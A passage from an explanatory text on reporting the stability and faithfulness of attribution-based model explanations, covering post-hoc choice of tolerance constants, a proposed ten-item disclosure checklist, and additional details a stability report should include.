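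If the hospital had chosen the constant afterwards, it could have made almost any result pass. The rewording that changed the coloured area by 0.55 would satisfy the bound with L = 2.25. But at the tolerance of 0.40, that constant allows a change of 0.10 + 2.25 × 0.40 = 1, the largest possible change.

### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes the exact output that the attribution explains, any rescaling or thresholding before display, the reference input, the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance. It also includes at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They do not present it as an agreed standard.

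Their own examples show that a stability score needs more detail than this. The example for an image classifier gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 but omits the norm, the number of neighbours and whether the attributions were rescaled. Without those details, a reader can't compare the figure with anyone else's. The example for a credit model includes a measure of faithfulness but not of stability.

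A report on stability should therefore also include:

- the changes that the test allowed, and who decided that they preserved the meaning
- both distances, with their units and any rescaling
- the tolerance and the constant for each pair of modalities, the reason for choosing them, and whether the researchers fixed them before the test
- the search method, the number of neighbours per input, and whether the score is a maximum, a quantile or an average
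- the distance between reruns and the distance between explanations of unrelated inputs
- the number of pairs that the researchers excluded because the prediction changed or the inputs were too far apart
- a faithfulness score for the same explanations

Publishing the input change, explanation change and output change for each pair would be even better. An engineer and a radiologist need different limits, and each could apply their own to these numbers without repeating the experiment.
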